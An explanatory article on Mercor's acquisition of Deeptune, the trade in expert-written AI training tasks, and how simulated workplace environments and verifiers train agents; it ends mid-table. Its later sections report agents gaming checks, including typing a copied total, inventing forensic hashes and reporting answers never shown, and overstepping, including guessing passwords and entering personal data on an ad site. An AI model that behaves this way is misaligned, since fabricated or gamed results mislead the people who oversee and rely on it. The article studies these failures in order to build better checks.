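# Mercor's acquisition of Deeptune, a startup its chief executive had invested in

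## Mercor, Deeptune and the market for AI training

On 9 July 2026 Mercor, a San Francisco company that pays lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals to help train artificial intelligence, announced that it was buying Deeptune, a small New York startup. Deeptune builds imitations of workplace software in which AI agents practise. These agents are models that use software to carry out tasks over many steps, rather than only answering in text. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had personally invested in Deeptune's $43 million funding round, announced in March. He told Fortune that the prospect of a purchase had been "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for investing (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). A day later, The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* raised a conflict-of-interest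 question, noting that nobody had reported whether Mercor's board or outside investors looked at Foody's personal stake before the deal went through.

Mercor's main customers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They pay it for professional judgement in a form that a model can learn from. A doctor might rank several of a model's diagnoses, or a lawyer might write the memo that a good associate would produce. More and more often, the expert sets a task for the model and writes the criteria for grading the result.

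The people who do this are independent contractors, whom Mercor calls its expert network. Foody (2026), in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, counted more than five million of them. They are better understood as a pool that Mercor can call on, since they cannot all be at work. Mercor reports in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* that experts earn over $4 million a day in total, which would be about 80 cents each for five million people. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, reported more than 30,000 active contractors in October 2025, earning $85 an hour on average.

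### From hiring engineers to training models

Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded Mercor in January 2023. They had been on the same high-school debate team in San Jose, California, and were in their second year of university, Foody and Midha at Georgetown and Hiremath at Harvard. They started by placing programmers. At a hackathon in São Paulo, they realized they could match companies with skilled engineers abroad, handle the paperwork and keep a cut. According to Roytburg (2025) in *Meet the world’s youngest self-made billionaire*, the first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor passed on roughly 70% of it.

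At first the founders did the matching by hand from their dormitory rooms, using WhatsApp and Google Sheets. By mid-2023 they could not keep up, according to Contrary Research, so they built a program that gave applicants 20-minute video interviews. It let Mercor vet far more people than its small staff could have spoken to.

Mercor's turn towards AI training began with a meeting in August 2023. A customer introduced the founders to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and two days later they met its founding team, without Musk. xAI didn't need human experts yet, because it was still at the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. But the founders left convinced that models would soon need expert teachers, and that somebody would have to find and test them. This account comes from Quinn's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, a profile published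 by the venture firm Felicis, which has invested in Mercor, so it is largely the founders' version.

Mercor first supplied the AI laboratories through Scale AI, a pioneer of data labelling, which took on more than 1,000 of Mercor's engineers for the work. The engineers complained about missed pay and a badly run platform, and Foody and Hiremath decided to sell directly to the laboratories. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, stopped working with Scale. Contrary Research counts Mercor among the suppliers that picked up the work.

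Foody and Hiremath now sign Mercor's company page as co-chief executives, although Foody signed the Deeptune announcement as CEO. Midha, formerly chief operating officer, chairs the board. Contrary Research estimates that each of the three holds 22% of the company.

### From labelled examples to practice

The people who trained the chatbots of the early 2020s mostly supplied labelled examples. Some wrote questions and good answers for the model to imitate. Others compared the model's answers and marked the one they preferred. Companies could hire almost anyone for this work, and they hired in large numbers. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody dated this era from 2020 to around 2024.

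By then the method was becoming less effective. As models improved, untrained workers had less to teach them, and Quinn writes that the returns from simple labelling had been diminishing for some time. A finished answer also leaves out most of the work that went into it. In the July announcement, Foody said this work includes navigating messy documents and old software, making hundreds of small decisions, and knowing what to do when something breaks.

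In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a task and receives a score, and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write out the right steps, as long as there is a way to tell whether the result is good. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, trace the present wave of this training to OpenAI's o1 model, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Office work came later and is harder to score, because tasks such as reviewing a contract have no answer key.

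A training environment is simulated software with tasks set in it and checks that score the result. Deeptune calls one a "training gym". A verifier is the program, rubric or judge that decides whether an agent completed a task. Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of Excel in which the agent has to turn a raw table into a summary of revenue by region. The verifier compares the agent's table with a correct one. A legal memo has no single correct version, so its verifier is usually a rubric, which is a list of statements about the agent's work that another model marks as true or false.

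One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories that trail the leaders still lean towards labelled examples, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

Much of Mercor's business depends on whether the newer training will keep needing people. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody argued that a model cannot write the criteria for judging its own mistakes, because it may get half of them wrong and a model cannot learn from that much noise. He has a commercial interest in this argument, since Mercor supplies human experts, but he also named exceptions. Mathematics has clear right answers. In cybersecurity, an attacking agent and a defending agent can test each other, and a weak model can learn from tasks that a stronger one writes. Contrary Research considers the main long-term threat to Mercor to be that models could produce enough of their own training data to reduce demand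 for human experts.

For now, AI laboratories are buying training environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The sellers include specialist startups, of which Deeptune was one, and older data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Handshake. Laboratories also build their own environments, partly to avoid paying suppliers' margins and to keep their training plans private.

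### How a project runs

A project starts when a laboratory wants its model to do better at something, such as corporate law. Foody said in the Sequoia Capital talk that laboratories most often buy by the task, settling on a type of task and a price and ordering in volume. Some customers might take 50,000 tasks a month. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before any margin, and prices range from $50 to $10,000 per task. Barber and Denain heard $200 to $2,000 from several people across the market. A laboratory can also buy ready-made sets of tasks that Mercor sells to more than one customer, or pay for experts by the hour and organise them itself.

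To find people, Mercor keeps a standing advertisement open for each field and draws on the applicants when a project begins, often at short notice, according to its *Legal Expert (J.D./LL.B.)*. Mercor's *Explore open AI roles for lawyers* gives lawyers' typical pay as $55 to $150 an hour or more. Successful applicants receive an offer letter after the automated interview. The next steps in Mercor's *Project Onboarding* are similar to those for an ordinary job: a confidentiality agreement, a tax form, identity and background checks, and a desktop program that tracks working hours for weekly pay.

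The work takes place in a web application, which Mercor describes to its contractors in *RL Studio (RLS)*. A writer creates a task consisting of a prompt, any files the model will need, and a rubric with one criterion per row. A reviewer approves the task or sends it back with comments, and further quality checks may follow before it counts as finished.

Contractors sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders see little of this. But Mercor publishes benchmarks, sets of tasks for comparing models, and its papers on them describe how experts made the tasks. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that covers banking, consulting, law and medicine. Candidates had to pass an interview of 30 to 45 minutes and then a paid assessment of one to two hours. A reviewer had to approve each prompt before its author wrote the rubric, which was then reviewed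 too.

In one of the prompts, an investment firm is considering buying a European distributor of heating and air-conditioning supplies. The model receives a financial spreadsheet and has to work out the returns from selling the business in either of two years. The first of the rubric's ten criteria is a net annual return to investors of 29.79% from the earlier sale, with any answer from 29.49% to 30.09% accepted. A language model does the marking, which takes no knowledge of finance because the banker has already used that knowledge to write the question and set the target figure.

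A later benchmark, for agents, took more work to build. For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out a project for five to ten days, with one person playing the customer. The teams produced the kinds of emails, spreadsheets and drafts a real job would, 166 files on average, and experts then wrote tasks that an agent could complete only by using those files. To check the tasks, other experts did 96 of the 480 from scratch. In 10% of those, they found a minor fault in the prompt, rubric or labels, even after several rounds of review.

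Deeptune builds the imitation software in which such tasks run, work that few lawyers or bankers could do. Mercor was already a paying customer when it announced the purchase.

### The financial terms

Foody was an angel investor in Deeptune, meaning that he invested his own money in the young company. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led Deeptune's Series A. A Series A is a startup's first large round of funding from venture capital firms, which specialise in young companies. Later rounds are called Series B, Series C and so on. Series A investors usually receive preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack, such as a first claim on the proceeds of a sale.

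A funding round also produces a valuation of the whole company, based on the price investors pay for their shares. If an investor pays $10 million for a tenth of a company, the valuation is $100 million, even if nobody has offered that sum for the whole company. Mercor's valuation was $10 billion in October 2025 and $20 billion in November 2026, when Foody (2026) announced a $750 million round in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

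Mercor's first contract, for a developer at $500 a week, illustrates its revenue figures. Gross billings are everything customers pay, here $500. Net revenue is what Mercor keeps after paying its contractors, here about $150. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. One week of that contract gives a run rate of $26,000 in gross billings, or about $7,800 in net revenue, even if the client cancels the week after. News reports often call the run rate "ARR."

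Mercor's headline revenue figures are gross. The company said that its run rate had reached $2 billion in June 2026. Contractors take 60 to 70% of that, according to The Next Web, which credited The Information, leaving Mercor with $600 million to $800 million. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports nearly $1 billion for the AI training business of Handshake, a rival, and that figure is also annualised gross revenue.

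Contrary Research puts Mercor's cut at about 35%, a figure that dates back to February 2024, but uses it both as a mark-up on workers' pay and as a share of the customer's bill. For work paid at $85 an hour, a 35% mark-up would bring the bill to about $115, of which Mercor would keep 26%. If Mercor instead keeps 35% of the bill, the customer pays about $131. Only the second reading fits the range reported by The Next Web.

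## Deeptune from 2022 to early 2026: from video dubbing to simulated workplaces

Deeptune started out translating videos. Its chief executive, Tim Lupo, said in a podcast interview that he met his co-founder when both were among the first employees of Hebbia, a New York startup whose AI software analyses large collections of documents (Coeus Collective, *GaryVee and Alexis Ohanian’s Bet on the Future of AI in Hollywood*, 2024). *Deeptune*, a page on the jobs site Rocketlist, gives 2022 as the year they founded the company.

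Their first known funding round followed in early 2023. Seven Seven Six, the venture firm of Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, led the $3.1 million round, according to SPEEDA Edge's *AI dubbing platform Deeptune raises USD 3.1 million in a pre-seed funding* (2023). The angel investors included Gary Vaynerchuk, who runs the advertising agency VaynerMedia, and George Sivulka, the founder of Hebbia, where Lupo had worked. Andreessen Horowitz led a $130 million round for Hebbia and later led Deeptune's Series A.

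### The dubbing business

Deeptune wanted the audience to hear the original speaker's voice in the new language, rather than a second actor speaking the translated lines, as in conventional dubbing. With a Python library that Deeptune published, a programmer supplies a recording of a voice, a target language and a text, and the software generates the speech.

One early user was Adam Waheed, a comedian whose YouTube videos often drew more than 50 million views each. Sternlicht (2023), in *YouTube stars like MrBeast and Adam Waheed are using A.I. to speak*, reported that Waheed was using Deeptune to translate videos into French, Italian, Spanish and other languages, which took about 15 minutes per video. He planned to start a Spanish channel using the software and thought translation could triple his annual views, from 11.5 billion to about 35 billion. Waheed had also invested in Deeptune.

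The same article contains two reasons to doubt that dubbing for YouTubers would become a large business. YouTube had already invited thousands of creators to try its own dubbing tool, and a startup would struggle to charge for something the platform provided. Advertisers also paid less for foreign views, as Waheed acknowledged, and an executive at an agency representing more than 200 creators told Sternlicht that translation had made little difference to earnings because most of the money was in the United States.

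By August 2024 Lupo was pitching the software to large entertainment studios as well as individual creators. ToolDirectory.AI's *Deeptune* (2026), a directory entry that reads like the company's own marketing, describes two products. Deeptune Studio let professional translators transcribe, translate and edit a film and match the actors' lips to the new words, supposedly ten times faster and more cheaply than before. Deeptune Live dubbed broadcasts in real time. Lupo told Coeus Collective that everyone in the industry knew dubbing would work the way Deeptune imagined within five to ten years.

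### The change to training environments

By Lupo's later account, Deeptune was building training environments within months of the dubbing interview, which Coeus Collective released on 27 August 2024. In March 2026 he said that the company had built its first one "a bit over a year ago", as reported by Lazarus (2026) in *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’*. That points to the winter of 2024–25.

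Revenue probably came a little later. In a job advertisement posted on 3 October 2025, *Member of Technical Staff* (2025), Deeptune said that it built training gyms for AI agents and had gone from zero to a seven-figure run rate in under six months. If that period ended when the advertisement appeared, Deeptune began selling environments in April 2025 or later. Starting from zero also suggests that dubbing was bringing in no revenue by then, or that Deeptune did not count it.

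Foody's account starts earlier. He wrote in the July 2026 announcement that he had met Lupo two years before and admired his conviction that environments would become the main bottleneck for AI. That would be July 2024, a month before the dubbing interview came out. Both accounts could be true, since a founder may explore a new business while still promoting the old one. But Foody was writing in retrospect about a company he was buying, and "two years" may be a round number.

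Lupo does not seem to have explained the change publicly. One plausible reason is competition from YouTube's tool. Another is that AI laboratories were starting to spend heavily on environments, and a small company can serve a few laboratories with large budgets more easily than thousands of video makers.

It is unclear what happened to the dubbing product. In June 2026, ToolDirectory.AI still listed it as a paid service, with a review date of 1 June, although Deeptune had been describing itself as a builder of training gyms for at least eight months. The entry dates from 2024 and may be out of date.

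Even less is known about the co-founder, whom Coeus Collective's notes on the interview mention but don't name. The October 2025 advertisement offered applicants a call with "Tim, our founder", and Foody and Andreessen Horowitz also call Lupo the founder. Lazarus still called Lupo a co-founder in March 2026 but didn't mention another. The co-founder may have left around the time of the change, but these descriptions are weak evidence of that.

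### Growth from about six people to about 20

In October 2025 Deeptune said it had raised $5 million to date. It did not say where the $1.9 million beyond its 2023 round came from. An undated company profile with the same wording appears beneath a later advertisement, Deeptune's *Build Your Role*, and lists six employees. The matching text suggests that Deeptune had about six people when its run rate passed $1 million.

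In a job advertisement dated 7 March, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), Deeptune said it had "crossed $10M ARR in the last six months" and planned to grow tenfold during 2026. By that account, its annual recurring revenue passed $10 million sometime between September 2025 and March 2026. The company repeated the claim in *Founding Recruiter*, an advertisement for someone to find engineers and operations staff who were comfortable with 50 to 60 hours a week in the office.

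Deeptune announced its Series A twelve days after the March engineering advertisement. It had about 20 people at the time, all working together in New York. In October it had listed Glean, Uber, Retool and Hebbia among its founding team's former employers. By March it also named Anthropic, Scale AI and the data-analysis company Palantir, so some of the new staff had probably worked at or alongside the kind of AI lab Deeptune hoped to supply.

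A run rate of $10 million is about $500,000 per employee, which is high for a young company. But Deeptune's October advertisement offered engineers $175,000 to $300,000, and 20 people paid at the middle of that range would cost nearly $5 million a year, before any spending on computing. The revenue figures also come from recruitment advertisements, where a company has an incentive to base them on its best month.

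Deeptune was still tiny compared with Mercor, whose run rate was about $1 billion in early 2026. Even if Deeptune kept all of its revenue, that was only around 3% of what Mercor kept after paying its contractors. Using an estimate from the research firm ResearchAndMarkets, Lazarus put Deeptune "at the forefront" of a reinforcement learning market worth $11.6 billion in 2025, but Deeptune's run rate was less than a thousandth of that.

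### What Deeptune sold, and to whom

Deeptune's environments imitated software that office workers use, including Excel, the messaging program Slack, and Salesforce, which companies use to keep track of customers. They also imitated ticketing systems, where support staff log complaints, finance programs, and the monitoring tools that warn engineers when a website is failing.

Lupo described environments meant to resemble the workspace of an accountant, a lawyer or a software engineer, with several programs open at once because a real task rarely uses only one. A support agent might read a complaint in the ticketing system, look up the customer in Salesforce and ask a colleague about it in Slack. Lupo told Lazarus that AI could learn anything that fits into an environment, from editing a video to building the spreadsheet for a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed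 money.

Deeptune was already writing some tasks as well as building software when Mercor bought it, although Foody's announcement assigned the tasks to Mercor's experts and the software to Deeptune. *Investing in Deeptune* (Mascorro and Casado, 2026), Andreessen Horowitz's announcement of its investment, praised the speed at which Deeptune delivered environments, tasks and methods of evaluation. After the purchase, Rocketlist was also listing a vacancy at Deeptune for an expert in sales.

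An undated demonstration website for Deeptune offers ready-made or custom-built copies of software. According to the site, a research team could start training in under four hours and run more than 10,000 experiments at once. The site's address includes the word "demo", so it may be a mock-up, and its numbers are weak evidence of what customers received.

Deeptune described its customers only as leading AI laboratories. Lazarus named Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026, but as customers of Mercor. Deeptune employed former Anthropic staff, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown was one of its angel investors, but neither connection establishes that those companies bought its environments. Mercor is the only Deeptune customer on record. Some of Deeptune's work may have reached the laboratories through Mercor, which also sells to them, and part of Deeptune's revenue may have come from Mercor before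 the acquisition.

### "The first company to build an environment"

Lupo's claim to have built the first environment is wrong if he meant it literally. As Dataconomy notes, OpenAI released its "RL Gyms" in 2016, and DeepMind used a simulated board to train AlphaGo, its Go program. Those early environments were mostly games and simple control problems. But academic researchers released OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, in April 2024, when Deeptune was still selling dubbing.

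Lupo may have meant that Deeptune was the first startup to build imitations of office software for AI laboratories to train their models on. This narrower claim is more plausible, because most specialist companies in the field are young, but it is hard to check, because laboratories seldom disclose which environments they buy or build.

The claims about quantity are just as loose. In March 2026 Deeptune said that it had built hundreds of training gyms. In July Foody wrote that Deeptune had recreated "hundreds of enterprise applications" over the past two years. These figures count different things, because an application is a single program and a gym is an environment that may use several. The same copy of Excel could also serve both an accountant's environment and a banker's.

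A company can therefore make many environments from a few applications. Twelve applications yield 220 combinations of three, and varying the tasks would produce more environments. Deeptune could easily have reached its March figure with a few dozen programs, and the demonstration website mentions "50+" replicas.

Foody's figure would have required a much faster pace. Even if "hundreds" meant only 200 applications, Deeptune would have had to finish between two and three a week from the start of 2025 to July 2026, with about six employees for part of that time. It could conceivably have done so if the copies were partial. An agent learning to issue refunds needs only the few screens involved in a refund, and a programmer with AI tools can imitate those quickly. Complete copies of hundreds of business programs would be far beyond a team of 20. Foody may also have been using "applications" loosely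 to mean what Deeptune called gyms.

### The credit for better benchmark scores

Mascorro and Casado claimed that Deeptune's environments made AI models better at using computers. They wrote that the results were "already showing up in benchmark improvements" on OSWorld and Terminal-Bench.

OSWorld measures whether an agent can operate a desktop computer, using 369 tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a web browser setting. The agent looks at the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, and a script then inspects the computer to see whether the task is done. Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line, a text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. Its tasks include building a program from source code and setting up a server, and automated tests check the outcome. Both are close to what Deeptune sold, since Andreessen Horowitz described its specialities as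 computer use and code.

Mascorro and Casado reported OSWorld scores of 72.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, compared with 72.36% for people. OSWorld has 369 tasks, so Opus 4.6's lead over people was about one task. They reported no scores for Terminal-Bench. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since March 2026, so these scores are out of date.

Mascorro and Casado presented the scores as evidence of the whole field's progress, and did not say that either company had trained its model in Deeptune's environments. They also did not name any laboratory that had seen an improvement from using Deeptune's product, or give scores from before and after its use.

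SiliconANGLE's *Deeptune raises $43M to accelerate AI learning through virtual training gyms* (2026) made a stronger claim than Deeptune's own *Build Your Role*. Citing Mascorro, SiliconANGLE reported that Deeptune's approach had produced significant gains, allowing advanced models to operate computers as well as people can, and it quoted the two OSWorld scores as if they were the result. In *Build Your Role*, Deeptune said that its environments had "contributed to" recent breakthroughs in computer use, code generation and multi-step tasks.

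All of these statements come from Deeptune or an investor in it. In the standard disclaimer below the announcement, Andreessen Horowitz says that some of its information comes from its portfolio companies and that it has not independently verified that information. Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Deeptune cited a laboratory that had confirmed the credit.

Deeptune may not know how much its environments helped. Barber and Denain found that companies selling environments often cannot see how laboratories use them. A laboratory might train a model in an environment with reinforcement learning, or collect successful attempts there and train the model to imitate them. One founder told them it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers did of each. A new model also differs from its predecessor in many other ways, including its size, its earlier training and the environments its maker built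 or bought elsewhere.

A laboratory could measure the effect of Deeptune's environments by training two copies of the same model, one with them and one without, and comparing their scores. An outsider could not run that test, and a laboratory that had run it would have little reason to publish the result, because that would help competitors choose a supplier.

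## How a simulated workplace trains an AI agent

Deeptune has published little about how its training gyms work, so most of this section draws on far more detailed accounts of similar systems by researchers at Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and several universities. Deeptune's environments presumably work similarly, though details may differ.

### Software, tasks and verifiers

In the July announcement, Foody divided a training environment into software, tasks and verifiers. Others divide it similarly. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* lists a task, a grading rubric and a harness, the program that connects the model to its surroundings. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues use the same three parts as Foody in *Echoverse*, for a set of simulated web applications they built at Microsoft.

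Each Echoverse application has a web page, a server program and a database. In the copy of an online bank, the database holds the accounts, past transfers and unpaid bills, and the web page shows only a little of this at a time. Each task has an instruction, such as to pay a certain bill, and a reference result taken from the database. The verifier compares the agent's result with the reference.

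Real software is a poor place to train an agent. A half-trained agent might delete data or buy $5,000 items, as Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* points out. A website may also change overnight, which breaks steps that worked the day before. Many sites block automated visitors long before they reach the volume that training needs, and nobody outside a bank can check its database to see whether a payment went through.

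### One round of training

Suppose an agent must reconcile invoices in a spreadsheet. One sheet lists 40 supplier invoices, and another lists bank payments. The agent has to match payments to invoices, mark each invoice as settled or open, and calculate the total still owed.

The environment first resets the workbook to a stored copy, so that every attempt starts from identical data. It then sends the agent an observation, which may be a screenshot or the contents of some cells as text. The agent responds with an action, such as clicking a cell or entering a formula. The software carries out the action and returns a new observation. This continues until the agent declares the job finished or reaches a limit, which Pandya and colleagues set at 50 turns for reinforcement learning. The whole attempt is called a rollout. At the end, the verifier checks the result and gives a reward, here 1 for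 a pass and 0 for a failure.

The agent attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because the model chooses among likely actions partly at random. Say that two of eight rollouts pass. The training software needs to know how much better or worse each one was than the model's usual performance. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, a project of the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, calculate this as a group-relative advantage:

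advantage = (reward − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58.

The software then adjusts the model to make the actions in the two successful rollouts more likely and those in the six failures less likely. Each adjustment is proportional to the size of the advantage, so one success counts three times as much as one failure. Wang and colleagues also cap the effect of a single update and penalise the model for drifting too far from a fixed reference version.

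Each round changes the model only slightly. Pandya and colleagues collected eight rollouts on each of 16 tasks before every update and reported results after 50 updates, or 6,400 rollouts in total.

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. Trainers therefore look for tasks that the model sometimes solves. Amazon AGI Lab suggests concentrating on those with a success rate of roughly 30 to 70%. Pandya and colleagues had the model try each task four times beforehand and kept the task if it succeeded once, twice or three times. A task with a 25% success rate, like the invoices, would pass that filter about two times in three. Tasks also become easier for the model as it improves, so a laboratory needs a steady supply of harder ones.

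Pandya and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the invoice example would be +0.75 and −0.25. They object that dividing gives extra weight to tasks the model almost always or almost never solves. With the division, a successful rollout gets +2.65 if it is the only one in eight to pass, compared with +1.00 if four pass. Without it, the figures are closer together, at +0.875 and +0.5.

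A single score for a long attempt is also crude. One of the failed rollouts may have matched 39 invoices correctly and got only the last one wrong, yet the update discourages all of its actions equally. Trainers can reduce this problem by giving partial credit for work that is mostly right. Pandya and colleagues added a separate reward of 1 or 0 for each turn, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judging from screenshots whether the action had achieved anything. They weighted this reward equally with the one for the final outcome. An agent could collect per-turn rewards for actions that seemed useful without completing the task, so they withheld the final turn's reward if the outcome was wrong and penalised the agent for stopping with a wrong result.

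Training can also produce habits that nobody asked for. Wang and colleagues' agents learned to issue several actions at once, such as opening a menu, choosing "Export" and then choosing "PDF", which shortened their rollouts by 33 to 45%. The likely cause was a limit on steps, since attempts that finished in time received higher rewards than those that ran out. This habit was useful, but training can strengthen harmful habits in the same way.

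### A verifier that checks only the total

Suppose the correct amount still owed is $18,240, and the verifier reads only the cell that should contain it. Two agents match all the payments and write a formula that adds up the open invoices. A third finds the figure in an old email and types "18240" into the cell without matching the payments.

The verifier now passes three rollouts out of eight. The mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484, so each pass gets +1.29 and each failure −0.77. Typing in the number earns the same reward as reconciling the accounts, which now earns less than before. Typing also takes fewer steps and offers fewer chances for mistakes, so in later rounds it would probably succeed more often than reconciliation, and training would make it more common. The resulting agent would give accountants totals that don't update when a new invoice is added.

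*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a spreadsheet agent using a check with this weakness. The verifier opens the finished workbook in Excel, recalculates it, and compares the values in certain cells with those in a correct copy. Because it compares only values, a typed number can pass in place of a formula. It also doesn't check any other cells, so an agent could damage another part of the workbook without losing any reward.

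A better verifier would check each invoice's status. It could also edit an amount, recalculate the workbook and see whether the total changed. Someone has to devise and write these tests and make sure they accept every legitimate way of doing the job.

Agents have taken similar shortcuts in practice. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) describes an agent that followed the correct steps in a digital forensics program but invented the file fingerprints in its report instead of copying them from the screen. Another agent mistyped a number in a statistics program, which then displayed a wrong result, but the agent reported the right answer, which the program had never shown. Both scored well on their tasks, but a separate checklist for cheating caught them. Across about 3,000 attempts, the checklist flagged 21 high-scoring ones, 15 of them correctly. These agents were being tested,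 and the rate could rise in training, because every shortcut that earns a reward becomes more likely.

A verifier can also reject good work. In the Echoverse team-messaging application, the verifier no longer matched the data, and only 34% of the tasks could receive a valid grade. Repairs raised that to 99%. An agent trained on the faulty version would have learned to avoid correct actions.

### Stored data, rubrics and model judges

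The most direct check is to inspect what the application has stored. To grade a hotel booking, Pandya and colleagues compare the database before and after the attempt and look for a new booking with the right listing, dates and number of guests. The agent's own claim to have booked the room does not count. A language model makes the final comparison, so that an answer of $288 can match a reference of $287.62. It is given only the result and the reference, which makes the comparison easy, and it costs little enough to run on every rollout.

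Writing these checks takes more effort. Wang and colleagues say that building one complete task by hand, with its starting data and check, takes hours of expert work, so they gave the job to AI agents. One agent prepares the starting data and a finished version, and another writes the check without seeing the first agent's scripts. They separated the two jobs because an agent that does both tends to check whether its own construction steps took place, rather than whether the task is done.

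A check on stored data can miss harm an agent does while completing a task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot distinguish a clean edit from one that destroys a file and then recreates it. Echoverse ignores changes beyond those the task requires, so an agent doesn't lose credit for starring an email it was told to mark as read, but this could also let harmful changes pass. In the talk *From RL to IRL*, Mishra (2026), a researcher at Amazon AGI Lab, gives the example of an agent that files an expense report correctly and also sends the chief executive an unwanted resignation letter.

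Much office work can't be judged by checking a database entry, but experts can write rubrics for it. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates the customer support department of a computer-parts retailer. One criterion is that the agent's reply should point out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. The reward is the share of criteria met, so the agent can earn partial credit. The paper's authors all work for Surge AI, which sells training environments.

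Rubrics are expensive because an expert has to write one for every task. Grading with them still depends on a model's judgement, although Mehta and colleagues argue that narrow, factual criteria leave little room for error. The judge in their training system reads the agent's final response. An agent might therefore earn credit for saying it had processed a refund when it hadn't, unless one of the criteria is tied to the order records.

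The easiest option to set up is a model that reviews the rollout and decides whether it succeeded. This works for almost any task, but the model may wrongly pass a rollout because the agent confidently claimed to have finished. Aggarwal and colleagues compared three verifiers with human judgements on 60 rollouts. A model that gave a single verdict agreed with people 81.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 93.3% when the model had a checklist and answers hidden from the agent. Model-written scripts that inspected the finished files agreed only 43.3% of the time, mostly because they could not read the file formats. Checking stored data with a poorly written script can therefore be much less reliable than using a model to judge the rollout.

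Even a small verifier error rate matters when most attempts fail. The invoice task has six failures for every two successes. If the verifier wrongly passed one failed rollout in ten, about 23% of the rewarded rollouts would be failures. If only one attempt in eight succeeded, that share would rise to about 41%. Laboratories most want to buy hard tasks, which need the most accurate verifiers.

### Why a faithful copy is hard to build

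A programmer can copy the look of an application fairly quickly, but making the copy behave consistently takes longer. When an agent cancels a meeting, the meeting has to disappear from the other person's calendar too. The software also has to stop employees from approving payments without permission and keep an accurate record of who changed what.

The copy also needs believable data. Three invoices would make reconciliation trivial, while thousands of random ones would contain no sensible relationships between customers, orders and payments. Pandya and colleagues filled their lodging site with about 3,700 real rental listings from a public dataset. No such dataset exists for bank accounts or health records, so they generated that data. Mehta and colleagues gave their retailer more than 2,500 records of customers, products, orders and other items, including some with missing information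 or conflicting dates. The retailer's search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 searched for all of a product's November orders, received ten dating back only to the 18th, and treated them as the full list.

Pandya and colleagues call an environment deep if it supports every step of the work set in it, so a builder can leave out features the tasks never use. But a fault in one small control can make many tasks fail. Their agents could not reliably operate the guest-count box on the lodging site, though a person could have set it easily. After the box was fixed, the share of affected bookings that could be completed rose from 48% to 78%.

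Excel is especially difficult to copy because people depend on the exact behaviour of its formulas. Chi and colleagues ran their agent on Microsoft Excel itself. They found that LibreOffice, the free alternative, lacked many newer functions. A programming library for calculating Excel formulas covered 483 of 536 functions. Functions that a copy does include may still round numbers or handle errors differently. Running Excel itself required, among other things, separate Windows servers and a system for restarting the program when it used too much memory. Deeptune does not seem to have said how complete its version is.

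Many simulations also leave out everyday problems. The web applications of Wang and colleagues, for example, leave out logins, network delays and rare server failures. Mishra showed an early agent that entered an expense correctly and then found that its login had expired. It guessed passwords until the site blocked the account. When the page had an advertisement with a similar "Submit" button, the agent clicked the advertisement and began entering personal details on another website. Mishra recommends including slow pages, pop-ups and expired sessions in the training environment, so that an agent can learn to recover or hand the problem to a person.

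Adding these problems makes training harder to control. The comparison between eight rollouts depends on the agent facing the same task each time, and a random server crash could make a good attempt look like a bad one. A builder therefore has to introduce errors that are deliberate and repeatable, and keep accidental failures out of the scores.

Training requires many copies of the environment to run at once. With 16 tasks and eight rollouts each, Echoverse needs 128 separate copies for one update. If two agents shared an invoice workbook, one could mark a payment as matched while the other was still looking for it. Pandya and colleagues therefore give every rollout its own copy of the database, and Chi and colleagues give each one its own folder. Environments that run a whole operating system need more computing power. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *OSGym* to run more than a thousand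 such copies in parallel on a university budget.

### How much training improved the models

Four of these projects published scores from before and after training. Each figure below is the share of test tasks that the model completed.

| System | Software | Training material | Model | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echoverse | 12 simulated sets of web software | 21,009 successful rollouts by GPT-5.4, for imitation | Qwen3.5-9B | 36.5% to 67.1% |
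| Echoverse, reinforcement learning stage | Five of the same applications | 353 tasks | The model from the row above | 58.8% to 68.0% |
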